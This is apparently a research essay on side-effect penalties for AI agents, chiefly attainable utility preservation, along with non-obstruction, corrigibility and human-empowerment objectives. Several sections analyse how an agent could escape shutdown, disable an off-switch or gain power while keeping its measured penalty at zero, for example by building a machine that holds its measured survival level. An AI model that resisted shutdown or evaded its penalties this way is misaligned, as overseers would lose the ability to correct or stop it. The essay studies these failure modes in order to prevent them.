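Random auxiliary goals might do better here, but only to the extent that the agent depends on the people who die. An agent that relied on laboratory staff for electricity and supplies would lose abilities in a pandemic, and the AUP penalty would reflect that loss. An agent that could manage without them would be more dangerous, yet it would lose much less. Suppose the running example also had a choice called "escape" that leaves A and B open to the agent but leaves people able to reach only A. The agent's attainable utility stays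 the same for every goal, so the AUP penalty is zero, while people's average attainable utility falls from 2/3 to 1/2. (This calculation, like the others on the example, is an illustration and does not come from the sources.)

Turner's defence was that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid smaller harms, such as breaking vases, while people had power over it, because it would realise that causing them would get it into trouble. The first priority was therefore to prevent it from gaining power. This defence seems plausible for harms the system can foresee, but the virus escaped by accident.

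### When the agent is people's only means of acting

Krakovna also brought up SafeLife, an environment based on the Game of Life. Suppose a person cares only about the green patterns in a level. If the agent destroyed them all and nobody could make more, it would hardly matter to that person that the agent had gained no power.

Turner answered that the conjecture was never meant for SafeLife, where there is nobody for the agent to gain power over. People can affect a SafeLife level only through the agent, so it preserves their ability by preserving its own. In the real world, people act for themselves and the agent can get in their way. Turner said that where the boundary between the two kinds of case lies was a great question, and left it open.

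The delayed specification game belongs entirely with SafeLife, because the agent ends up serving the true objective and people can use any power it has gained. The Correction gridworld is different because people there can act themselves, by switching the agent off, and the agent can prevent them from doing so.

Many real systems would serve some people while competing with others. For example, a manager might use a company's scheduling assistant to book rooms, which puts the assistant in competition with everyone else in the building who needs them. The assistant's own ability to get rooms is a good proxy for the manager's ability but a poor one for the colleagues'.

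### A two-party version of the example

If people and the agent are separate parties, the same random goals can disagree about power. Suppose that after waiting, people choose between A and B themselves and choose well, which is worth 2/3 on average. After expanding, the agent chooses among A, B, C and D according to its own goal and nobody can correct it. With probability $q$ its goal is the true one, and the result is worth 4/5. Otherwise its goal is unrelated to the true one, and whatever it picks is worth 1/2 on average. Expanding is therefore worth

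$$\tfrac{4}{5}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = 0.5 + 0.3q$$

which exceeds 2/3 only if $q$ is above 5/9. The delayed game gave the same threshold when expanding put the announcement at risk. In both cases $q$ is the chance that the agent's power ends up serving the true goal.

If the agent can ask before it acts whether its goal is the true one, it expands when the answer is yes and waits when it is no. At $q = 1/2$, the expected value is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac45 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac{11}{15}$, compared with 2/3 for waiting without asking, so asking adds 1/15.

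| Chance that the agent's goal is right ($q$) | Value of expanding | Best choice without asking (waiting is worth 0.667) | Value of asking whether the goal is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | Wait | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.575 | Wait | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.650 | Wait | 0.067 |
| 0.75 | 0.725 | Expand | 0.042 |
| 0.95 | 0.785 | Expand | 0.008 |

If people could tell the agent the whole true objective, rather than just yes or no, it would expand no matter what they said and use its power for them. At $q = 1/2$, the full answer would be worth 2/15, twice as much as a yes-or-no answer.

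The disagreement also appears goal by goal. Suppose the agent's goal is wrong, so that it is equally likely to pick any of the four outcomes, whatever the true goal is. If it picks A or B, people do worse half the time than if they had chosen between the two themselves, and equally well otherwise. If it picks C or D, they do better a third of the time and worse two-thirds of the time. Overall, expanding is worse than waiting in 7/12 of cases, equally good in 1/4 and better in 1/6. When the score was the agent's own ability, expanding was never worse. The goals come from the same distribution in both cases, so the results differ only because of whose ability is scored.

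#### What the agent has to believe about itself

The example works only if the agent treats its own goal as a guess. An agent that simply maximises the reward function it was given judges every outcome by that function, so its $q$ is 1 by construction. A designer who thinks $q$ is closer to a half has a good reason to add a penalty, but that gives the agent no reason of its own to ask.

The agent must also expect its guess to stay uncorrected after it expands. Following that guess is the best it can do if it learns nothing more, because under the alternative every outcome has the same average value. If it expected people to tell it the true objective later, expanding would be worth 4/5 again and it would have no reason to wait. The agent will hold back only if it foresees that, once it has power, people's objections will no longer reach it or no longer change what it does.

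The agent also has to stay uncertain. At $q = 0.95$, asking is worth less than 0.01, so an agent that grows steadily more confident loses its reason to ask. This is the problem of fully updated deference.

Finally, people have to be good at getting what they want. If they picked the worse of A and B one time in five, waiting would be worth only 0.6, and the agent would expand whenever $q$ was above 1/3. An agent that thinks people choose badly therefore needs much less confidence in itself before it takes over.

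### Non-obstruction

Later in 2020 Turner defined a standard that scores people's ability directly. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals $S$ if switching it on leaves people no worse off for any goal in the set:

$$V_P\big(\text{on} \mid \pi_H^{(P)}, \pi_A\big) \;\ge\; V_P\big(\text{off} \mid \pi_H^{(P)}, \pi_A\big) \quad \text{for every } P \in S$$

People's plan $\pi_H^{(P)}$ depends on the goal $P$, but the AI's policy $\pi_A$ is the same for every goal. Only losses count, so a gain for one goal can't make up for a loss to another. The set of goals leaves out those that no AI could satisfy, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI.

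Turner's small example is a game in which people left to themselves can have either doughnuts or dogs. If they switch the AI on, it chooses for them, and it can also choose pancakes. A policy of always choosing pancakes suits people who like pancakes best and obstructs everyone else. Always choosing doughnuts, or always choosing dogs, would also obstruct anyone who prefers something else, because the outcome would not depend on what people want.

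An AI with a single policy can be non-obstructive for many goals if it leaves some control to people, whose actions do depend on what they want. Turner uses this to explain why corrigibility, which means letting people correct an agent without manipulating them, is worth having. Corrigibility is a means to non-obstruction, but an AI can have either one without the other. A corrigible AI might act too fast for anyone to correct it in time, and an AI that refuses all correction might still leave people better able to achieve anything they chose. Shah thought that Turner undersold corrigibility, because people who can keep correcting a slow enough system can make it helpful as well as harmless.

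Non-obstruction distinguishes two cases that AUP penalizes equally because the agent's ability grows by the same amount in both. If the agent in the running example expands and then lets people choose among all four outcomes, it obstructs no goal. If it expands and chooses for itself, it obstructs 7/12 of random goals on average when its own goal is wrong.

Turner offered the standard as a way of thinking about AI systems, not as something to build into one, since nobody can write down what people would do for every goal they might have. The comparison with "off" is also hard to define. One reader pointed out that people whose AI failed to start might switch on another just like it, so the baseline would still include such an AI. Turner suggested comparing with what people could achieve on their own over a limited period, such as a month.

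*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses non-obstruction alongside its own condition, shutdown instructability, and proves that this condition is enough to preserve human autonomy and avoid harm to the user. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates the condition as three requirements: the agent must shut down when told to, people must actually tell it to whenever the information they have favours shutdown, and shutting down must not itself be harmful. The second requirement matters because an obedient agent could otherwise keep people from finding out that anything was wrong.

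### Scoring other people's prospects

Several proposals put people's ability into the agent's reward. An early one, *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), gives an agent extra reward based on the prospects of others who share its environment. It assumes a probability distribution over value functions, each of which measures how well someone can expect to do from a given state. These people can have different abilities from the agent's, and they don't have to act optimally.

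The idea was tested in a gridworld workshop where two agents must each build a box. Both need to enter a factory, and there is only one key. An agent that maximized only its own reward left with the key, scoring −24 while the other agent scored −123. Returning the key would have lowered its score by one point and raised the other agent's to −33. The first agent returned the key once its reward included the other agent's with a weight above about 0.011. A penalty on the first agent's own ability would give it no reason to return the key, since holding the key lets it enter the factory at any time.

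A loss-only version counts each person's prospects only up to their level in the starting state. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the difference with agents who take turns playing with a doll. Under the standard version, the acting agent moves the doll closer to most of the others, while under the loss-only version it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one of them worse off. They acknowledge that neither version specifies where a realistic distribution over value functions would come from. AUP avoids this problem because it needs no model of anyone but the agent.

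### Measuring people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticise AUP for measuring ability from the agent's perspective, and they propose an agent whose whole objective is to maintain and increase human power. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, they estimate $C_g$, the probability that the person would achieve it, discounted for delay. The estimate takes into account the person's mistakes and what the AI will do. The person's power, in bits, is

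$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is above 1, so that a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits. Taking the final outcomes as the goals in the running example, people have 1 bit after waiting and 2 bits if the agent expands and lets them choose. If the agent expands and always picks the same outcome itself, they have none.

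This agent forms no beliefs about what people actually want, but it sometimes asks before acting, because people give orders by mistake and an irreversible action ends their chance to change their minds. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, where people err 10 per cent of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent asks for confirmation once and then obeys. An agent can therefore have a reason to ask without being uncertain about the true objective.

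The converse of Shah's question is why protecting people's power should limit the agent's. Heitzig and Potham's analysis suggests that it might not. Their agent would usually let people pause it, but in most versions of their model it would disable a button that could destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also gain more power than it gives away, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. AUP would discourage that gain in power, regardless of its effect on people.

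An agent that protects people's power also needs to know whose power to protect. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to increase one user's control over a gridworld that a bystander also occupied. They measured control by how much a person's actions affect later states. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one acting at random, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's control in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The assistants had no incentive to harm the bystander, but their objective didn't include the bystander's control. More capable assistants did not always reduce that control further, and the assistant's objective had a large effect even when the layout stayed the same.

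### Protecting a supervisor's options

A narrower approach protects only the options that a supervisor needs. Nayebi gives the agent five objectives in strict order of priority, with weights far enough apart that success at a lower one can't make up for failure at a higher one. The first three are deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth. The fourth is an AUP penalty adapted to an agent that can't observe the whole state, and the last is the task. The switch objective penalises any change in the probability that the switch works. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the optimal agent always waits for the human's decision when it can. The top objective rewards waiting directly, so this result doesn't depend on the agent being uncertain about its task.

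A control that works today may stop having an effect as a system develops. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, describe a delivery system with many agents, in which a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. Over time the agents learn to store and share old routes. The supervisor can still withhold new routes, but deliveries to the closed region continue, even though no agent has broken a rule. Han and Boyle contrast this with AUP, which protects a single agent's options. They propose that at every stage of a system's growth, at least one intervention open to the supervisor should keep the forbidden effect rare while the rest of the service continues. In the delivery system, this could be a gate that releases a vehicle only with current authorisation for its destination, provided that somebody installs and tests it before the agents learn to do without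 new routes.

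## Random, reachability and learned goals compared

Someone has to choose the goals a penalty covers, whether it protects the agent's options or a supervisor's. If those goals are hypotheses about what people value, choosing them amounts to choosing a prior over what people might want. Goals used only to detect changes in the agent's power just need to become easier or harder to attain as that power changes, and some sets that do this well would be very strange priors.

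### Random rewards over states

In the 2019 gridworlds, Turner and colleagues created each of their thirty auxiliary goals by giving every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Under this prior, knowing how much people value one state doesn't help predict how much they value any other. They are equally likely to prefer a broken vase or an intact one, and moving a chair by one square could matter to them as much as injuring a worker. By the counting argument, gaining power is still at least as good as not gaining it for most of these goals. A gain in power therefore raises many attainable utilities at once, which increases the AUP penalty.

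Turner and colleagues put the success of just five random goals down to a correlation between attainable utilities. A theorem in the appendix to the SafeLife paper, also by Turner and colleagues, explains part of that correlation. If the agent can travel between states $s$ and $s'$ in at most $k$ steps in either direction, then for every goal with rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\big|V_R(s) - V_R(s')\big| \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

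An agent that would rather be in the other state can go there, losing at most $k$ steps of reward. With $\gamma = 0.996$ and $k = 5$, the difference in attainable utility is at most about 5, while the highest possible attainable utility is 250. An action the agent can quickly undo therefore changes attainable utility only slightly, whatever the goal, so only changes that are slow or impossible to reverse can produce a large penalty.

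The five-goal result is much weaker evidence about gains in power than about losses of it. Turner and colleagues varied the number of goals only for the model-free version of AUP, which fails the off-switch test at any useful penalty weight. The evidence that a few goals are enough comes from worlds such as Options, where the agent's mistake is to destroy its own options.

### One goal for every state

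Relative reachability uses a more systematic set of goals. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent one goal for each state of the world, which is to reach that state. They designed it to improve on a cruder test of whether the agent can still return to a baseline state. Any irreversible action fails that test completely, so once an agent has broken one vase, the test gives it no reason to avoid breaking more.

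Write $\rho(s,x)$ for the reachability of state $x$ from state $s$, which is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks with the number of steps it needs. If $s'$ is the baseline state, the penalty for being in $s$ is the average loss of reachability:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(\rho(s',x)-\rho(s,x),\,0\big)$$

As a prior over human values, this set implies that people want exactly one arrangement of the world and that every arrangement is equally likely to be the one they want. (Krakovna's later future-task method uses such a prior explicitly.) Suppose a room contains a hundred vases and nothing else that can change, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. Ignoring delays, breaking $k$ vases makes a share $1 - 2^{-k}$ of all arrangements unreachable. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and almost 1 for all hundred. (This and the other calculations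 with invented numbers are illustrations that don't come from the sources.) The penalty grows with the damage, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but the penalty for breaking every vase is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. This results from the prior, because half of its goals require the first vase to be broken.

Under these goals, gaining power is never worse than waiting if it keeps every existing option open. In the running example, expanding makes C and D reachable and keeps A and B, so this holds for expanding. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it gives expanding no penalty. If a designer kept the same goals but used AUP's absolute value and scale, the penalty for expanding would be 1, twice the penalty for damage. With random goals, the penalty for damage is slightly larger, at 0.25 against 0.2 for expanding. The results differ because under a random goal that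 ranks C first, A or B is usually a fairly good substitute, whereas under a goal that rewards only C, the others have no value.

Krakovna and colleagues compared reachability goals with general reward functions, testing each with a loss-only penalty and with an absolute penalty that also counted gains. In a world with a crate that the agent could push into a corner, both kinds of goal led to near-optimal behaviour. In the off-switch world, with a baseline in which the agent never acted, the treatment of gains changed the outcome but the kind of goal did not. Agents with either kind of goal disabled the switch under the loss-only penalty and left it alone under the absolute one. Turner and colleagues likewise expected relative reachability to pass all five of their tests if it adopted AUP's no-op baseline and absolute value.

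AUP can reproduce these goals by giving a reward of 1 for the target state and 0 elsewhere, as long as the agent cannot reach the target again in the same episode. Otherwise, repeated visits add up and the attainable utility no longer measures reachability. The exact method is hard to use in practice because it has to track every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a few representative states instead, and giving more weight to states people care about, with the weights learned from human feedback. The weighted version would come closest to a real prior over human values, but the designer would then have to learn about those values, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

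### All computable utility functions

The original 2018 version of AUP used every computable utility function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a history of the agent's actions and observations, rather than a sample of goals. The penalty gives each function $u$ a weight of $2^{-\ell(u)}$, where $\ell(u)$ is the length in bits of a program that computes it. These weights work much like prior probabilities, which the later formula lacks, and strongly favour simple goals. A function whose program is 100 bits longer gets about $10^{30}$ times less weight. Any faithful description of what people want would presumably be long, so it would get almost no weight.

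One commenter on TurnTrout's post pointed out that the agent's own goal may also be very complex. Getting better at achieving that goal would then add almost nothing to the penalty, so the agent could build a powerful helper devoted to it, as long as the helper would serve the simpler goals on request.

The main theorem of the 2018 post, "no free attainable utility", is that any action that changes the agent's attainable utility for its own goal, compared with doing nothing, also changes the attainable utility of at least one other function.

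Another commenter found a gap in the proof. An action that makes a good outcome more likely may also make bad outcomes more likely, so the attainable utility of the other function need not rise. The commenter repaired the proof with a function that gives one fixed value to every history beginning with the action and a different value to every history beginning with the no-op. The repair works for any action other than the no-op, but the theorem guarantees little, because the function whose attainable utility changes may reward only pressing a particular button and may have a tiny weight in the penalty.

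Whether these functions agree about power depends on the kind of power. They agree about shutdown by definition, because an agent that has been switched off receives an empty record from then on, and every function gives an empty record the value 0. Escaping shutdown can therefore raise attainable utilities across the whole set and lower none.

Other kinds of power are different, because a function in this set can reward the agent's actions as well as its observations. Turner later analysed an agent that flips pixels on a screen, where one first move leaves all its later moves without effect. If goals depend only on the images, losing control rules out most of the possible histories, but if they also depend on the moves, equally many histories follow each first move. Random goals then split evenly between the first moves and lose little if the agent makes one they don't favour, as in the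 running example when goals depended on how the agent reached an outcome. The penalty for losing control would therefore be very small. The simplicity weights could change this, but we cannot work out how from the counting argument, because it treats relabelled functions alike.

Another commenter objected that AUP depends crucially on having a good set of utilities. The commenter compared an agent that turns off its observations for an hour with one that releases a sub-agent to kill everyone and replace them with robots that behave as the people would have. If the agent later observes the same things in both cases, no function of those observations can distinguish them.

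Krakovna worried about the opposite problem, that random functions would respond mostly to things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. An agent that can't perceive air molecules would avoid this, but the same limits might stop it from noticing a poisonous gas. Turner objected that AUP concerns the agent's ability to obtain observations that score well, and doesn't require a list of the important facts about the world. Krakovna replied that the agent's model still has to represent those observations, and that the choice of representation would affect the penalty.

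### Goals learned from earlier tasks

The obvious way to get less arbitrary goals is to reuse ones that people have already given the agent. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, before giving it a more ambitious task. The Q-functions it learned for the earlier tasks become the auxiliary goals. The agent would then be penalized for breaking vases, making a mess or damaging the equipment, even though nobody wrote a rule against these. Turner and colleagues speculate, without testing it, that a small sample of somewhat relevant goals would be enough when the agent sees only part of the world.

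This set is a far better prior over human values than random rewards, because people did want those tasks done. But it is very narrow, since each goal covers only its own task and the set assigns no probability to things people want but have never asked a robot to do. Krakovna suggested a broader version, with rewards for a wide sample of things people care about, leaving the agent to generalise to the rest. Choosing the sample might be hard, but Krakovna thought it unlikely to be as hard as learning human values in general.

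Narrow goals can also miss a gain in power. Suppose the agent in the running example learned two earlier tasks, reaching A and reaching B. It can already do both after waiting, so expanding doesn't change how well it can do either. The table compares AUP's penalties for these two learned goals, for random goals, and for one goal per outcome. All three use the absolute value, AUP's scale and a penalty weight of 1.

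| Choice now | Outcomes still open | Random goals | One goal per outcome | Earlier tasks A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damage | A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Swap | A, C, D | 0.275 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Expand | A, B, C, D | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

The earlier tasks protect A and B well, but they give the agent no reason to avoid gaining power. In practice, more power would often let it do those tasks faster or more reliably, which would increase the penalty. But an agent that already does them almost perfectly has little room to improve, so its penalty for gaining power would be small.

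Drawing the goals from earlier tasks would not necessarily make the set disagree about power either. An agent that had taken control of a whole workshop could still hand over tools when people asked, so even a helpful goal like handing over tools would not count against the takeover.

Learning directly from complaints might come closer to what people want. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which an agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback, then reduces those effects as much as it can without letting its task performance fall by more than a fixed amount. The agent can learn that people dislike a particular side effect, but only after someone tells it.

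### The single learned goal in SafeLife

Random rewards over states were impractical in SafeLife, which has billions of states. The agent would almost never visit the few with the highest rewards, and could not learn how to reach them. Turner and colleagues therefore generated a goal that a neural network could learn, without telling the agent anything about side effects.

The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. Turner and colleagues used these images to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then tries to reconstruct it. Their autoencoder compressed each image to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network trained for a million steps to estimate that reward's attainable utility. The agent then trained for 3.9 million steps on its primary reward minus the AUP penalty. The penalty weight rose from 0.001 to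 0.1 during this training, because a heavy penalty from the start might have taught the agent to do nothing.

The agent earned the primary reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The reward did not depend on the green patterns, which the agent was supposed to leave alone. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells' final positions differed from what they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern added roughly 4 to the score. The main baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the primary reward alone.

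| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns, new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A simpler agent, penalised for every cell that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP when removing red cells and on the building levels with more green cells. Those levels contain no random changes, so this agent's penalty was close to the side-effect score. On levels where yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP is more useful there because it does not penalise changes that would have happened without the agent.

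The SafeLife goal makes no sense as a sample of human values, because it amounts to complete certainty that people want images with a high compression code. An agent that adopted it as its only hypothesis would have no uncertainty about power or anything else, and so no reason to ask questions. The goal may work as a detector of damage because, as Turner and colleagues suspect, destroying green patterns reduces the attainable utility of many goals at once. If so, almost any one of those goals could be used to detect the damage.

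They also tried an auxiliary goal made by shrinking the image and giving each pixel a random weight. On levels with random yellow cells, the agent with this goal had 48 per cent fewer side effects than PPO and earned as much reward as the agent with the autoencoder's goal. The random goal did little to reduce side effects when the task was to remove red cells, and it was clearly worse than the autoencoder's goal on the easy building levels. Both agents had one auxiliary goal, so the content of the goal mattered, or at least how easily a network could learn it.

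The penalty may also have improved AUP's results by helping the agent learn. The AUP agent learned some tasks faster than PPO did, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty acted as an extra hint about the task. They also warn that effects far from the agent may not show up in its auxiliary values, which would be a serious weakness in a detector of power over other people.

#### Adding more goals

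Turner and colleagues also tried two, four and eight goals on the easy building levels. Because the penalty is an average over the goals, adding more goals should not by itself increase the penalty.

| Auxiliary goals | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

With four goals, the agent lost more than two-thirds of its reward and still caused nearly as many side effects as PPO. With eight, it caused few side effects but achieved almost nothing. These results surprised Turner and colleagues, because more goals had helped in the gridworlds. In the same table, AUP with one goal caused 52 per cent of PPO's side effects, compared with 28 per cent on the same kind of level in the main experiment. Performance depended heavily on which levels the generator produced.

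Training errors seem a more likely cause than conflict between the goals. The autoencoder still compressed each image to one number, and the paper defines every auxiliary reward as that number or a positive multiple of it. On that description, the eight goals were the same goal, with eight networks separately estimating its attainable utility. If the estimates were accurate, averaging them would at most have rescaled the penalty. Rescaling cannot explain the four-goal result either, because with one goal, raising the final penalty weight to 0.5 reduced the reward to 12.1 but also reduced the side-effect score to 0.99.

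A separate test varied the content of the goal. Turner and colleagues let the autoencoder use 4, 16 or 64 numbers and took a random weighted sum of them as the single auxiliary reward. The side-effect scores were 2.52, 2.91 and 2.49, not much worse than 2.19 with one number, and rewards ranged from 25.6 to 35.4. They found that goals based on more numbers were harder to learn. Nobody has yet shown what a varied set of well-learned goals would do in SafeLife.

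### How the absolute value hides disagreement

Even a set whose goals did disagree about power would not make AUP behave like an uncertain agent. Suppose that resisting shutdown raises the attainable utility of three goals by 0.3 each and lowers that of a fourth by 0.9, perhaps because the fourth rewards never having disobeyed an order. The signed changes average to zero, but the absolute changes average to

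$$\frac{0.3+0.3+0.3+0.9}{4} = 0.45$$

Suppose resisting shutdown instead raises all four attainable utilities in a set by 0.45. The mean absolute change is the same, so AUP's penalty for resistance, before scaling, is the same in both cases.

With the divided set, an agent that treated the four goals as equally likely value hypotheses would expect to gain nothing by resisting shutdown. If it could first ask which goal is correct, it would resist under the three that favour resisting and accept shutdown under the fourth, for an expected gain of 0.225. With the unanimous set, it would resist without asking, since no answer could change its choice.

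The two quantities are related exactly. Let $G$ be the total of all gains divided by the number of goals, and $L$ the total of all losses divided by the same number. The signed average is $G - L$ and the mean absolute change is $G + L$. An agent choosing between the action and doing nothing expects $G$ if it asks first, and the larger of $G - L$ and 0 if it does not, so the value of asking is the smaller of $G$ and $L$. It follows that

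$$\underbrace{G+L}_{\text{mean absolute change}} = \underbrace{|G-L|}_{\text{net change}} + \;2\,\underbrace{\min(G,L)}_{\text{value of asking}}$$

The detector reading needs the net change, since power is average attainable utility, while the hypothesis reading needs the value of asking. AUP adds them together, and the total doesn't determine either one. In the running example, the unscaled penalty for expanding is 2/15, all of it net change. For the swap, the net gain is 1/12 and the value of asking is 1/20, which counts twice, so the penalty is 11/60.

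*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a descendant of AUP that averages only the losses across several Q-functions. Its penalty for resisting shutdown would be 0.225 with the divided set and zero with the unanimous one, so it distinguishes the two sets, but in a way most designers would not want. Random goals are close to unanimous about shutdown, so this penalty would have the same weakness as loss-only AUP in the off-switch test.

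### Diluting the penalty

Averaging also makes an action's measured effect smaller when the auxiliary set includes more goals that the action doesn't affect. In an example from 2018, an agent can spill paint on a square or enter a closet through a one-way door. Its four auxiliary goals are to have the square painted, to have it unpainted, to be in the closet and to be outside it. Spilling the paint makes one of the four unattainable, so the average change is 1/4. Entering the closet makes two unattainable, because the agent can no longer paint the square or get outside, so the average change is 1/2. If a designer added four goals about a garden that neither action affects, the averages would fall to 1/8 and 1/4, although the paint and the closet would matter just as much as before.

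AUP's scale doesn't prevent this. In the divided set, if each goal has an attainable utility of 1 when the agent does nothing, the penalty for resisting shutdown is $1.8/4 = 0.45$ before weighting. Adding sixteen goals that resistance does not affect, also with attainable utilities of 1, reduces the penalty to $1.8/20 = 0.09$. At the default penalty weight of 0.67, this lowers the primary reward above which the agent would resist shutdown from about 0.30 to about 0.06.

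The designer could multiply the penalty weight by five to make up for the extra goals. But an action that changed all twenty attainable utilities by 0.1 would then have a penalty of 0.335 instead of 0.067, so the agent might avoid ordinary work. It is better to divide each action's penalty by the penalty for a mild reference action, such as making one paperclip, because goals that neither action affects add nothing to either sum and so don't change the ratio.

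Dilution is a minor problem for random rewards over the states of a small gridworld, because every goal assigns a value to every state and most important actions affect many goals. It is a bigger problem for goals learned from earlier tasks. If a robot has learned a hundred jobs and only one involves vases, its average penalty for breaking a vase would be small.

### Power as a common currency

In a 2018 post, Turner suggested that the content of the goals hardly matters for an advanced agent, because power is useful for achieving goals in general. The post divides utility functions into those that never change their value, those that switch value after some particular history, and those that an agent can satisfy better with more effort. Resources and a good position help with the last kind, whatever the function rewards. A penalty based on such functions would track changes in power even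 if none of them concerned people.

The same argument undermines the idea that the goals represent what people might want. Suppose an action gives the agent enough power to raise every attainable utility by 0.3, and each goal's content adds or subtracts a further 0.1, so that half the utilities rise by 0.4 and half by 0.2. The designer could detect the gain from any single goal, and an uncertain agent would see no point in asking, because the action is good for every goal. Now suppose the content adds or subtracts 0.5, so that half the utilities rise by 0.8 and half fall by 0.2. The action is now good for some goals and bad for others, and asking is worth 0.1. But the mean absolute change is 0.5, which overstates the change in power by 0.2, and an estimate from one goal could be far off in size and even have the wrong sign. The more evenly a change in power affects different goals, the fewer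 goals the designer needs to detect it, and the less the agent can learn from those goals about rival views of what people want.

The experiments give the suggestion moderate support. Five random goals were enough in small worlds, and reachability goals led to much the same behaviour as general reward functions. In SafeLife, however, a goal based on a randomly weighted image did much worse than one based on a compressed image on some tasks. Differences in how well the networks learned might explain this, but a designer still has to use goals that an agent can learn. None of these experiments measured whether attainable utilities change together when an agent gains power over people, the main case in Turner's argument.

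In a proof by Nayebi, the content of the auxiliary goals matters little, as long as they are sufficiently different from the agent's other objectives. But less depends on them there, because a separate, higher-ranked objective already protects the off-switch. AUP relies on the auxiliary goals alone to detect an escape from shutdown. If they detect it only because power helps with all of them, a designer could replace the varied set with one goal that tracks power as directly as possible, such as staying switched on.

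## Survival or the agent's own reward as the only auxiliary goal

In 2020, Turner considered using survival as the only auxiliary goal, with a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. An agent becomes better able to survive when it gathers resources, escapes shutdown or takes over the world, so AUP would penalise all of these. Turner thought that if the penalty compared acting with waiting over a week instead of one step, this single goal would penalise the agent's behaviour in every standard story of an AI catastrophe, without any information about human values.

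Survival tracks power because an agent can't do anything once it is switched off. Thorstad, summarising the power-seeking theorems, describes shutdown as an extreme way of closing off future options. But survival is an absurd candidate for the true objective, because it would mean that people care only about keeping the agent running. An agent with that as its only value hypothesis would resist shutdown without asking anyone. A designer therefore has good reason to use the survival goal for detecting power, but to leave it out of a sample of possible human values.

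Even as a detector, the survival goal has limits. Suppose $h$ is the lowest chance of being switched off at each step that the agent can achieve. Its attainable utility for survival is then $1/(1-\gamma(1-h))$. With $\gamma = 0.996$, this is about 72 if $h$ is one in a hundred, 200 if it is one in a thousand, and 250 if it is zero. (This calculation and the others below with invented numbers are illustrations, not taken from the sources.) Once an agent is hard to switch off, further power can barely increase its attainable utility for survival, however much it helps with other things. Side effects that don't affect the agent's survival, such as a broken vase, also go undetected.

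### Gaining power while measured survival stays level

Turner's own objection was that a capable agent could find plans that separate its measured ability to survive from its power. Suppose the agent builds a machine that monitors its behaviour. If the agent starts trying to survive for as long as possible, the machine holds it to the level of survival it would have had after doing nothing.

The attainable utility of survival is what the agent would get if it pursued survival. The machine keeps this the same as after a no-op, so the penalty is zero. But the agent actually pursues its primary reward, so the machine never intervenes and the agent can use all the power it has gained. Turner later said that random auxiliary goals have the same weakness, since a similar device could hold their attainable utilities constant too.

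### Replacing survival with the agent's own reward

Turner reasoned that an agent usually gains power to get better at earning its own reward. The most direct remedy is to make that reward the auxiliary goal:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\big|Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\big|}{Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

The agent could become better at its task without becoming measurably better at surviving, but when the auxiliary goal is its own reward $R$, any improvement at earning $R$ is also an improvement at the auxiliary goal.

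One might object that this agent maximises $R_{\text{AUP}}$, not $R$, and might find a way to do much better at $R_{\text{AUP}}$ while $R$ stays level. Turner answered that the penalty only ever subtracts, so in every state the most $R_{\text{AUP}}$ the agent can get is no greater than the most $R$ it can get. Keeping attainable $R$ low therefore also keeps attainable $R_{\text{AUP}}$ low. Turner acknowledged that attainable $R_{\text{AUP}}$ can still rise until it reaches attainable $R$.

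If the only auxiliary goal in this version counts as a value hypothesis, the agent has just one hypothesis, the reward function that the designer suspected of being wrong. In the delayed specification game of Turner and colleagues, an agent with a single hypothesis learns nothing from the announcement, so it maximises $R$ from the beginning and gains whatever power helps. The own-reward agent therefore holds back because the designer penalises getting better at the task, not because the agent is uncertain about its objective.

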